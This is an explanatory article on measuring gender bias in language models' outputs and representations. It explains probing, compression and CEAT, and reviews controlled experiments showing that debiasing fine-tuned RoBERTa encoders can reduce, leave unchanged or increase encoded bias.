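# Does Debiasing a Language Model's Outputs Change Its Internal Representations?

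## Measuring bias in outputs and in representations

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Companies and researchers adapt these models to many tasks, such as sorting job applications, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and answering questions in conversation. The models also learn patterns about gender, race and other social groups from the human-written text, and these patterns can lead to unequal treatment. For example, a recruiting system may miss female surgeons more often than male surgeons. Debiasing is training that aims to reduce such differences.

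Developers mostly judge debiasing by a model's outputs. To produce an output, the model first turns the input text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which can serve many tasks. When debiasing makes the outputs fairer, the representations may have changed, or the model's last step may use the same representations differently. The difference matters to anyone who reuses the model for a new task. Finding out which happened requires measuring bias in both the outputs and the representations.

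### From a biography to a prediction

Much of the research uses the same task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations from a public archive of web pages. Each biography opens with a sentence that names the occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained a classifier to predict the occupation from the remaining details, such as a degree from Lehigh University and some years of work in weight loss surgery and patient support. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits the data to women and men.

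Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, ran this task on RoBERTa, a language model with about 120 million adjustable weights. RoBERTa splits the biography into words and pieces of words and assigns each one a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list using the lists around it, so the numbers for "surgery" come to depend on the words "weight loss" before it. A marker at the start of the text has its own list of 768 numbers, which serves as the representation of the whole biography.

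The model's encoder produces representations, and a much smaller classification head sits on top of it. For each of the 28 occupations, the head multiplies the representation's 768 numbers by 768 corresponding weights and adds up the results. It then converts the 28 totals into probabilities. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write the model as f(x) = F(R(x)), where x is the text, R is the encoder and F is the head.

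Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the encoder learns from ordinary text, in RoBERTa's case by predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, researchers train the encoder further, together with the head, on biographies with known occupations. They can also freeze the encoder and train only the head, in which case the representations cannot change.

Chat models have a similar structure, except that their last layer assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Pretraining produces a base model, and further training to make it behave as its developers want produces an aligned model.

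### Bias in outputs

Extrinsic bias is bias in what a model outputs on a task. The most common measure in the biography task is the gap in true positive rates, or TPR gap. The true positive rate for female nurses is the share of female nurses whom the classifier correctly labels as nurses. De-Arteaga and colleagues define it for a gender g and an occupation y as

TPR(g, y) = P(prediction is y, given gender g and true occupation y)

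and the gap for women is the rate for women minus the rate for men. In their data, one simple classifier found 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Such a gap makes an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 percent of the surgeons whom the classifier found.

A model has one gap for each occupation, so researchers need a way to summarize the gaps. Orgad and colleagues use two summaries, and an invented example with three occupations shows how they differ.

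| Occupation | Share of women | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Teacher | 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Surgeon | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

One summary adds up the gaps, ignoring their signs, to measure how much the treatment of women and men differs. Here the sum is 0.40. The other is the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each occupation, which measures how closely the pattern of differences follows existing imbalances. Here it is almost exactly 1, because the classifier does best on women where women are common and worst where they are rare. A debiasing method can improve one summary without changing the other. For example, if debiasing shrinks every gap to a tenth of its size, the sum drops to 0.04 but the correlation stays the same.

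Researchers compute similar gaps for other measures. The false positive rate for nurses is the share of people in other occupations that the classifier wrongly labels as nurses. Precision is the share of people labelled as nurses who really are nurses.

Three further metrics compare whole distributions. Independence holds if predictions have the same distribution for women and men, regardless of their real occupations. Separation holds if predictions have the same distribution for women and men who share an occupation. Sufficiency holds if, among people who receive the same prediction, real occupations have the same distribution for women and men. Orgad and colleagues score a model by its distance from each condition, so zero means no bias. The conditions can conflict. For example, a classifier that never makes a mistake satisfies separation but violates independence when women and men hold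 different jobs.

A second common task is coreference resolution, working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. The WinoBias test set contains pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" and the same sentence with "she". In both, the pronoun refers to the physician. The usual bias score is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. F1 is a standard accuracy measure that combines precision (the share of predicted links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links that are found).

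Some metrics measure bias in a model's outputs without comparing them to correct answers. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) gives the example of comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer". These metrics suit chat models because many of the questions people ask them have no single right answer.

### Bias in representations

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's representations, measured without reference to a task's outputs. Its link to harm is less direct than that of output bias. Orgad and Belinkov contrast a true positive rate (TPR) gap in a system that filters job applications, which causes qualified women to be overlooked, with the finding that male names lie close to career words in a model's representations. The second finding alone doesn't show who would be worse off. Intrinsic metrics are appealing because they describe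 the part of the model that later users inherit.

The oldest of these metrics in wide use is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, designed it for word embeddings, an earlier technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT needs four sets of words, for instance male names (X), female names (Y), career words (A) and family words (B). For each name w it computes

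s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "Amy" has an average cosine of 0.20 with the career words and 0.35 with the family words, its score is −0.15. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

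effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose the male names average +0.08, the female names average −0.08, and the standard deviation over all the names is 0.10. The effect size is then 1.6. The maximum is 2, which occurs when all the male names share one score and all the female names share a lower one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found 1.81 for these categories in a popular set of embeddings. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) explains that a positive value means the association runs in the expected direction and a negative value means it runs the other way. By convention, 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. The score is accompanied by a significance test, which reshuffles the names between X and Y many times and counts how often this produces a larger difference.

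In current models, a word's representation depends on the sentence around it. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, therefore extended WEAT into the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT. They gathered sentences containing the test words from Reddit comments. They then drew one representation per word at random and computed a WEAT effect size, repeating this 10,000 times. CEAT reports an average of the results that gives noisier ones less weight. The spread of the results is also informative, because the same bias can be strong in some contexts and absent in others.

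Another approach looks for a gender direction, a line in representation space along which texts about women and men differ. One simple way to find it is to subtract the average representation of texts about women from that of texts about men. Projecting a representation onto this line gives a number for how far it lies towards the male or female end. Researchers first applied this approach to fixed embeddings and later to context-dependent ones. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) reviews 2019 work that projected occupation words from ELMo, an early context-dependent model, into a two-dimensional gender subspace. Projection alone cannot show whether the model uses the information along the line. Researchers can test this with directional ablation, in which they delete the part of every representation that lies along the line and check whether the outputs change.

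### Probes and compression

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from frozen representations. In the biography task, researchers run each text through the encoder, store the 768 numbers it outputs, and train the probe to predict from them whether the person is a woman or a man. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain information about gender that a simple classifier can use.

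A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the probe can memorise labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with probes for labels assigned to each word at random. On the lowest layer of ELMo, accuracy was 93.7 percent for the real labels and 96.3 percent for the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better than parts of speech.

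Voita and Titov proposed to measure instead how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations of 1,000 biographies. Only the sender knows the 1,000 gender labels. With no help from the representations, each yes-or-no label costs one bit, so the whole message costs 1,000 bits. This is the uniform code. (With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.)

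The online code uses the representations, and it works in blocks:

1. The sender transmits a small first block at the uniform rate. Orgad and colleagues use 2 percent of the data, which would be 20 labels and 20 bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender transmits the next block with the help of the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits: 0.15 bits if p was 0.9, one bit if p was 0.5.
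4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until all the labels have gone across.

Suppose the remaining 980 labels cost 230 bits. That is about 0.23 bits each, the price of predictions that typically put 85 percent on the correct answer. The total is 250 bits, and the score is

compression = uniform code length / online code length = 1,000 / 250 = 4

A higher score means that gender is easier to read from the representations, which Orgad and colleagues call extractability. The score depends on both how quickly the probe learns and how good it becomes, because poor predictions in the early blocks permanently add to the total number of bits. Memorising does not help the probe predict labels it has yet to see, so random labels should need more bits than real ones. In the ELMo comparison, the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for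 the real ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on that layer. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them and code length in none. The method remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the online code gives tighter estimates than the other standard method, the variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe directly.

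A score of 1 means that the representations saved no bits. Mendelson and Belinkov give 1 as the lower limit, yet Orgad and colleagues report values of 0.83 and 0.96 in their coreference experiments. The formula allows scores below 1 because confident mistakes take many bits to encode. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01, that label takes 6.6 bits instead of one. Enough such mistakes make the online code longer than the uniform code. For example, 1,000 labels that take 1,200 bits have a compression of 0.83.

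Scores can be compared only if they come from the same probing data. For example, an untrained encoder with random weights scored 5.61 on the biographies and 0.83 on the coreference sentences.

### Debiasing methods

The relevant methods are forms of extrinsic debiasing, which is training meant to make a model's outputs on a task less biased. Most of them edit the task's training data before fine-tuning.

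Scrubbing deletes words that directly indicate a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and Orgad and colleagues also removed words such as "husband" and "wife". A classifier could still predict gender from the scrubbed biographies with up to 68 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Balancing changes the number of texts of each kind without editing them. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 biographies of nurses, 900 of women and 100 of men. Subsampling discards 800 of the women's biographies, so that 100 of each remain. Oversampling keeps everything and repeats the men's biographies until there are 900. Either way, gender by itself no longer helps to predict who is a nurse, but the encoder's input still contains the pronouns that scrubbing would remove.

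Anonymization and counterfactual augmentation are common in coreference resolution. Anonymization removes named entities, such as people and organisations. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of a sentence with the gender swapped, such as "the physician said she was late" for "the physician said he was late".

Other methods change the training objective. Mendelson and Belinkov examined several that aim to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer in a dataset. A deliberately weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model's training then gives less weight to examples that can be solved with the shortcut alone.

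Developers of chat models work on the answers because they have no list of occupations to balance. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. In safety training, developers fine-tune the model on prompts that invite harmful or prejudiced replies, each paired with the reply they want, which may be a refusal.

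None of these methods sets a target for the representations, so any change that extrinsic debiasing makes inside the encoder is a by-product. Earlier work on word embeddings did set such a target. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) altered the embeddings directly so that a word like "nurse" would be equally far from "he" and "she".

### Gender information and gender stereotypes

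One goal in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* was to keep some links to gender, such as the one between "man" and "father", which is part of the meaning of "father". Encoding gender is different from encoding a stereotype about it. If the representation of Nancy Lee's biography encodes that she is a woman, it contains a fact about the text, and translating the biography into French requires that fact. The representation of the word "nurse" alone encodes a stereotype if it leans towards the female end of the gender direction, because it then contains an assumption about people the text has not described.

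The metrics detect different things. WEAT and CEAT test for associations between groups and concepts, so they are meant to detect stereotypes. Probes detect whatever their labels describe. Orgad and colleagues trained one probe to predict the gender of the person in a biography. For coreference, they trained another to predict the stereotypical gender of a profession from the profession word, with the pronouns masked. Both probes yield a compression score, but "gender extractability" refers to a person's gender in the first case and a profession's stereotypical gender in the second.

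Readable gender information does not necessarily produce unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural classifier gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no TPR gap. A high score from the biography probe does show that the information is available to the current classification head and to any head trained later.

Researchers who measured encoded bias before and after extrinsic debiasing have reported three different results. Encoded bias can fall, and later users of the encoder may then get some of the benefit. It can stay about the same while the outputs improve, which is superficial debiasing, and the bias can return when someone retrains the model. It can also rise, meaning that it can be extracted with a probe more easily from the debiased model than from the original.

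## Why fair outputs do not require changed representations

All three results are mathematically possible. If a model's representations contain no information about gender, its outputs cannot contain any either. But the outputs can be free of gender information even when the representations contain it, because the classification head does not have to use everything the encoder provides.

### A guarantee in one direction

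A representation is statistically independent of gender if it has the same distribution for women and men. Suppose a head shortlists every applicant whose representation falls in a certain region. If the representation is independent of gender, women's and men's representations fall in that region equally often, so the head shortlists both groups at the same rate. This holds for any region, and therefore for any head, including one trained later for another task.

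This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, apply it to representations that are only nearly independent of group membership. They measure the gap between two groups by total variation, the largest difference in their chances of falling in any one region. The total variation between the outputs for women and men never exceeds the total variation between their representations. If the representations differ by 0.1, no head can shortlist women and men at rates more than 10 percentage points apart.

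*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar guarantee for mutual information, the number of bits a representation reveals about gender. Limiting those bits also limits the gap in selection rates for every head.

### Two remedies with identical outputs

Consider a recruiting model whose representation has only two coordinates. The first is skill, s, which ranges evenly from 0 to 2 among both women and men. The second is gender, g, which is +1 for men and −1 for women. The head learned from biased decisions and computes

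score = 1 × s + 0.5 × g

The model shortlists anyone who scores at least 1. Men therefore need a skill of 0.5 and women need 1.5, so it shortlists 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women.

Remedy A changes the head by setting the gender weight to 0. Remedy B changes the encoder so that the second coordinate is always 0. Both give every applicant a score equal to their skill, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two remedies.

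Suppose a new user keeps the encoder and retrains the head on the old, biased decisions. Under remedy A, the head can recover the weight of 0.5 and reproduce those decisions exactly. Under remedy B, the head receives only skill, so it treats equally skilled women and men alike. At skill levels between 0.5 and 1.5, the old decisions were to accept every man and reject every woman, so the head cannot reproduce them all. With equal numbers of women and men, its decisions differ from the old ones in at least a quarter of cases.

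| | Original | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of a woman with skill 1.2 | (1.2, −1) | (1.2, −1) | (1.2, 0) |
| Her score | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Women and men shortlisted | 25%, 75% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Best possible probe accuracy for gender | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shortlisted after retraining on biased decisions | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | Equal rates |

Remedy A is purely superficial debiasing. If the head gives the gender coordinate no weight, the encoder could double that coordinate without changing the outputs, so a model can produce fair outputs even when its representations contain more gender information than before. Some debiasing methods have increased extractability in experiments on dataset shortcuts.

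Remedy A has a close counterpart in image classification, where models often identify an object by its background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that these models learn features of both the object and the background. Retraining only the last layer made large models rely less on backgrounds and took minutes on a single GPU. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the improvement mainly to smaller last-layer weights on the misleading features, which remain in the representation.

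Specialised training of the whole network may not give much better features either. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared it with ordinary training on several image and text problems in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. After they retrained the last layer of each model on data without the misleading correlation, the features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised training. But this test measures how well the useful features work, not how much misleading information remains.

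### Independence and equal error rates

Even complete independence does not guarantee a TPR gap of zero when base rates differ, meaning the correct answer is "yes" more often for one group than the other.

Suppose that 40 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants are qualified. The skill coordinate is now correlated with gender, so deleting the gender coordinate no longer makes the representation independent of gender. To make it independent, an encoder would have to remove some information about skill as well. Any head using that representation would then select women and men at the same rate, say 30 percent. At best, it would select all the qualified women and some unqualified ones, but only 30 of every 40 qualified men, so the true positive rates would be 100 percent for women and 75 percent for men.

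Zhao and Gordon proved that if two groups are selected at equal rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In this example, the difference is 0.20 and each group's error rate is 0.10, so the sum is the minimum possible.

They also tested the trade-off on 1994 US census data, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women. They trained a network to hide gender in its representations and gradually increased the pressure to do so. At the highest pressure, the gap in selection rates fell from 0.189 to 0.028, but the difference between the groups' error rates barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.112. The sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360.

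Equal true and false positive rates require a different condition, which is independence from group membership among people who share the same correct answer. Because the correct answer depends on the task, so does the guarantee. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that, outside trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equal error rates on two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions on both.

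They also proved that no useful representation can guarantee equal selection rates for every population. For example, Remedy B gives equal rates in the original applicant pool because women and men there have the same distribution of skill. If the women who apply to another employer tend to be more skilled than the men, the same encoder and head will shortlist women at a higher rate. Whether a representation is independent of gender therefore depends on the population.

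### How training reaches the encoder

Debiasing by fine-tuning can produce either remedy, or something in between. Fine-tuning measures the model's error with a number called the loss, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it. The signal reaches the encoder through the head. For a linear head with one score,

slope of loss for coordinate j = slope of loss for the score × head weight on coordinate j

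If the head gives a coordinate no weight, changing that coordinate has no effect on the loss, so the encoder receives no gradient to change it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula for this gradient in a simple two-layer network.

Suppose the recruiting model's encoder computes the second coordinate as c × g, where g represents gender, and the head multiplies it by w. Initially, c = 1 and w = 0.5, so gender contributes 0.5 × g to the score. Fine-tuning on fair decisions must bring the product c × w to zero. Assume it does so in very small steps, without changing how the model handles skill.

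1. The slope for w is proportional to c, and the slope for c is proportional to w. At the start, w therefore changes twice as fast as c.
2. These linked changes keep c² − w² constant, at 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
3. Training stops when the product is zero, which happens at w = 0 and c = √0.75, or about 0.87.

The encoder has changed slightly, but a probe can still recover gender perfectly, and a new head needs a weight of only 0.58 to restore the original bias. The outputs alone do not determine whether the encoder keeps this information. If the starting values are swapped, so that c = 0.5 and w = 1, the outputs before and after debiasing are the same as in the first case, but training ends with c = 0 and the encoder loses the gender coordinate.

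In real networks, too, the starting point affects how far the encoder moves. Kumar and colleagues found that training the head first and then the whole model changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, which starts with a random head. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the features of images like those in the training data more than the features of other images. By the same reasoning, debiasing on biographies could change how a model represents gender in biographies more than in other kinds of text.

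Filtering a chatbot's replies after the model has written them cannot change the encoder, and neither can training only the head or adjusting thresholds. For example, the original recruiting model would shortlist the same people as remedies A and B if its threshold were 1.5 for men and 0.5 for women.

### Training encoders to hide a group

Fair-representation learning is a direct attempt at remedy B. Its goal is an encoder that its owner can share without having to trust others to train fair models. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, train the encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the representation. The encoder learns to keep useful information while making the adversary fail.

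Their central theorem concerns the best possible adversary. For women and men, the adversary's score is

score = share of women identified correctly + share of men identified correctly − 1

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. By the theorem, no classifier built on the representation can have a larger gap in selection rates than the best adversary's score. The proof turns a biased classifier into an adversary. The original recruiting model shortlists 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone on the shortlist and "woman" for everyone else would correctly identify 75 percent of each group. Its score would be 0.5, which equals the gap in selection rates, and the best adversary must score at least as high.

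*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives a similar bound based on the lowest achievable error in predicting the group. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) calls an encoder ε-fair if the gap in selection rates is at most ε for every later model and task. Its goal is an algorithm that produces such an encoder with at least a chosen probability.

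Madras and colleagues also tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. They used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained several encoders, froze them, and then trained new classifiers on their outputs, without a fairness constraint, to predict ten types of insurance claim.

One encoder came from a model trained to predict a patient's risk of death with a fairness penalty on its outputs. On the new tasks, its difference in false positive rates plus its difference in false negative rates averaged 0.23, compared with 0.24 for an encoder without any fairness training. The encoder trained against an adversary that saw the representations averaged 0.16 and was the fairest on seven of the ten tasks.

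Fresh probes for age showed a similar pattern. They were 78.7 percent accurate without fairness training, 78.4 percent with the output penalty and 76.1 percent with the adversary. Always guessing the larger age group would be about 74 percent accurate. Fairness training on the outputs left age almost as readable as before, much as remedy A would. The networks were small and trained on tables of patient data, so the result does not establish what happens when developers fine-tune a large language model.

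### What a failed probe can show

The theorem needs the best possible adversary, but researchers can only train particular ones. When one probe fails, a different one might still succeed.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, demonstrated this with Twitter messages. They trained an encoder to predict whether a message was positive or negative, and used dialect as a proxy for whether its author was Black or white. The data were balanced, so race did not help with the task and guessing it would give 50 percent accuracy. A probe of the encoder still predicted race with 64.5 percent accuracy. They then trained the encoder against an adversary, whose accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, no better than guessing. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, it reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7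 percent on messages not used in the adversarial training. Using five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0 percent to 54.8 percent, which was still above chance.

Sometimes the information is still present, but in a form that a probe has trouble using. Gupta and colleagues re-examined two adversarial methods whose developers had reported near-perfect removal of a protected attribute from census data. A probe with the same design as the adversary failed on the raw representations, but it could predict the attribute after the researchers rescaled each coordinate to a standard average and spread. In the recruiting example, an encoder could shrink the gender coordinate from ±1 to ±0.001. A probe that learns in small steps might then miss it, although rescaling would restore it completely.

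If a stronger probe fails to recover an attribute from a representation, that is better evidence that the attribute is absent. *Fair Representation* (2021) used a seven-layer network with layers eight times as wide as its input, which is considerably stronger than the adversaries in earlier work. Even so, later users may have more powerful models than the people who certified the encoder. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes this as a challenge for auditors and regulators.

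Compression also depends on what a particular probe learns, so a fall in compression does not show that the encoder has lost the information. Researchers can also test the practical risk directly by retraining the classification head and checking whether the bias returns.

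## Controlled experiments on gender bias in fine-tuned encoders

In theory, encoded bias can fall, persist or rise when a model's outputs become fairer. Orgad and colleagues ran the first detailed experiments to find out what happens in practice. They debiased models on a task and then measured the representations, whereas earlier researchers had altered word embeddings and then looked for an effect on tasks.

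### Training the same encoder on different data

For the occupation task, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies: original, oversampled, subsampled and scrubbed. They used ten random seeds for each version, producing 40 models. The variation among models trained on the same version shows how much difference chance alone can make.

Each model then classified test biographies with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The researchers used a linear probe to compute compression on the same biographies.

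The coreference experiments followed the same plan. The researchers trained a coreference system with a RoBERTa encoder on each of four versions of OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text: the original, an anonymized version, a counterfactually augmented version, and a version with both changes. They tested the system on WinoBias and probed its representations of profession words. WinoBias contains few professions, so a probe could memorize them. To prevent this, the researchers gradually added professions to the probe's training data and tested it on those not yet added.

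### Effects in both directions

The table shows the averages for the occupation task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from ordinary fine-tuning on the original data. The TPR correlation is the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Training data | Compression | TPR correlation | Sum of TPR gaps | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
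| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 2.39 | 9.45 | 86.1% |
| Oversampled | 8.52* | 0.73 | 2.15* | 8.32* | 85.2%* |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32* | 1.60* | 1.22* | 86.1% |
| Scrubbed | 1.70* | 0.70* | 2.02* | 4.93* | 85.1%* |

Subsampling reduced bias in the outputs the most, cutting the average TPR gap from about 8.5 to 5.7 percentage points per occupation without reducing accuracy. But it barely changed the representations. The difference in compression, 4.12 against 3.57, was small compared with the standard deviation across seeds, which was more than 1.2 in both groups.

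Scrubbing, by contrast, improved the outputs less than subsampling did but cut compression by more than half. The code needed to send one gender label grew from about 0.24 bits with the ordinary model's representations to 0.59 bits with the scrubbed model's.

Oversampling made gender much easier to extract, roughly doubling compression to 8.52. Someone evaluating only the outputs could easily have missed this, because several output measures improved slightly, although one, the sum of the false positive rate gaps, worsened from 0.075 to 0.085. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies of an under-represented group encourages the model to link gender with occupation.

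The coreference results also went both ways.

| Training data | Compression | F1 gap on WinoBias | Sum of TPR gaps | Sufficiency | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 4.88 | 8.68 | 76.4 |
| Anonymized | 2.07* | 7.26 | 4.87 | 8.82 | 76.5 |
| Counterfactually augmented | 1.50* | 2.30* | 2.04* | 1.67* | 77.2* |
| Both | 1.54* | 2.42* | 2.01* | 1.56* | 77.2* |

Counterfactual augmentation reduced bias in both the outputs and the representations, and it slightly improved ordinary accuracy. Anonymization alone did not significantly change output bias or accuracy, and it made the stereotypical gender of professions slightly easier to extract. Earlier work had combined the two methods, which hid that augmentation produced nearly all of the benefit.

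### Retraining the head on biased data

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the bias would return with a new classification head. They froze each fine-tuned encoder, discarded its old head and trained ten new ones on the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Encoder's training data | TPR correlation, before → after | Sum of TPR gaps, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
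| Original | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 8.32 → 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 4.93 → 5.24 |

The subsampled model lost most of its advantage after retraining. Its TPR correlation had been 0.44 below the ordinary model's, and afterward it was only 0.07 below. Orgad and colleagues call this pattern superficial debiasing. The debiasing was not completely superficial, since the model kept about 40 percent of its original advantage in the sum of TPR gaps. But its sum of false positive rate gaps ended up higher than the ordinary model's, at 0.081 against 0.073.

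The scrubbed model had started with a smaller improvement in its outputs, but that improvement hardly changed with the new head. The oversampled model, which had the highest compression, became more biased than the ordinary model on all three measures in the table.

The sufficiency figures above come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The main table instead gives 1.32 for the subsampled model and 0.81 for the scrubbed one after retraining. A value of 1.32 would mean that almost no bias returned to the subsampled model on this measure, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The main table's separation score of 2.56 for the retrained scrubbed model also looks like an error, as the appendix gives 0.27.

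In coreference resolution, retraining restored part of the bias. The augmented model's F1 gap rose from 2.30 to 3.67, still well below the ordinary model's 6.07 after retraining. Combining augmentation with anonymization led to a smaller rise, from 2.42 to 2.86. Anonymization alone produced the largest gap after retraining, 7.42, and this time the difference from the ordinary model was statistically significant. The small increase in compression had correctly predicted the direction of this difference.

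### Debiasing without changing the encoder

Subsampling can improve the outputs without changing the encoder. Orgad and colleagues showed this in a control experiment where they froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only a linear head. The representations were therefore identical in every condition, with a compression of 10.12.

Training the head on subsampled biographies reduced the TPR correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and the sum of TPR gaps from 3.09 to 1.62. The fully fine-tuned subsampled model had almost the same sum, 1.60, even though gender was far easier to extract from the frozen encoder. The separation scores were also nearly identical (0.203 and 0.204). Models with very different representations can therefore look equally fair on some tests.

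Scrubbing did not help when the encoder was frozen. The sum of TPR gaps was 3.15, about the same as without debiasing, and the false positive rate gaps grew. Scrubbing's benefit in the main experiment seems to have depended on training the encoder, whereas training the head alone could achieve much of the benefit of subsampling.

Oversampling also gave different results when the encoder was frozen. It worked nearly as well as subsampling and halved the sum of TPR gaps to about 1.55, whereas the sum was 2.15 when the researchers trained the whole model. This may be because a large encoder can memorise repeated biographies, while a linear head has much less capacity to do so. The control experiment did not test this explanation directly.

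### How well compression and CEAT track output bias

If an intrinsic metric reliably tracked output bias, developers could use it when they lack labelled test data. Orgad and colleagues tested compression and CEAT by plotting each model as a point and fitting a straight line. They report R², the share of the variation in output bias that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean the metric predicts output bias perfectly, and 0 would mean it does not help at all.

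| Measure of output bias | Compression, before → after retraining | CEAT, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference: F1 gap | 0.82 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.01 |
| Coreference: sum of TPR gaps | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.00 |
| Occupations: TPR correlation | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Occupations: sum of TPR gaps | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| Occupations: sufficiency | 0.20 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
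| Occupations: sum of false positive rate gaps | 0.35 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.00 |

In coreference resolution, compression tracked output bias much better than CEAT did. In occupation classification, compression was only weakly related to the models' current output bias, but more strongly related to their output bias after retraining. Subsampling explains much of the change. Before retraining, the subsampled models combined low output bias with moderately high compression, so they fell far from any trend among the other models. Retraining restored their output bias and brought them closer to that trend.

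The false positive rate gaps are an exception, because the subsampled models had the largest gaps after retraining although their compression was fairly low. The researchers repeated the occupation experiments on DeBERTa, a similar encoder, and found weaker relationships that mostly changed in the same way. For sufficiency, R² rose from 0.02 to 0.25.

CEAT did not distinguish the occupation models. Its average ranged only from 0.22 to 0.29, even though compression varied fivefold. The comparison puts CEAT at some disadvantage, because the researchers computed compression on the task's own test data but CEAT on Reddit comments. They also used only one association test, which links male and female names to career and family, because no other test detected bias in the pretrained RoBERTa. They add that a name such as "Sarah" carries information about class and culture as well as gender, which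 can blur the result.

The high R² in coreference resolution could come mostly from the difference between models trained with and without counterfactual augmentation. Of the 40 models, those trained with it have low compression and low output bias, and those trained without it have high values of both. A line connecting two such clusters fits well even if compression is unrelated to bias within each one. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the appendix, R² would be roughly 0.8 even if compression and the F1 gap were unrelated among models trained on the same data. The result therefore supports using compression to compare these debiasing methods, but it is weak evidence that compression can rank two models trained with the same method.

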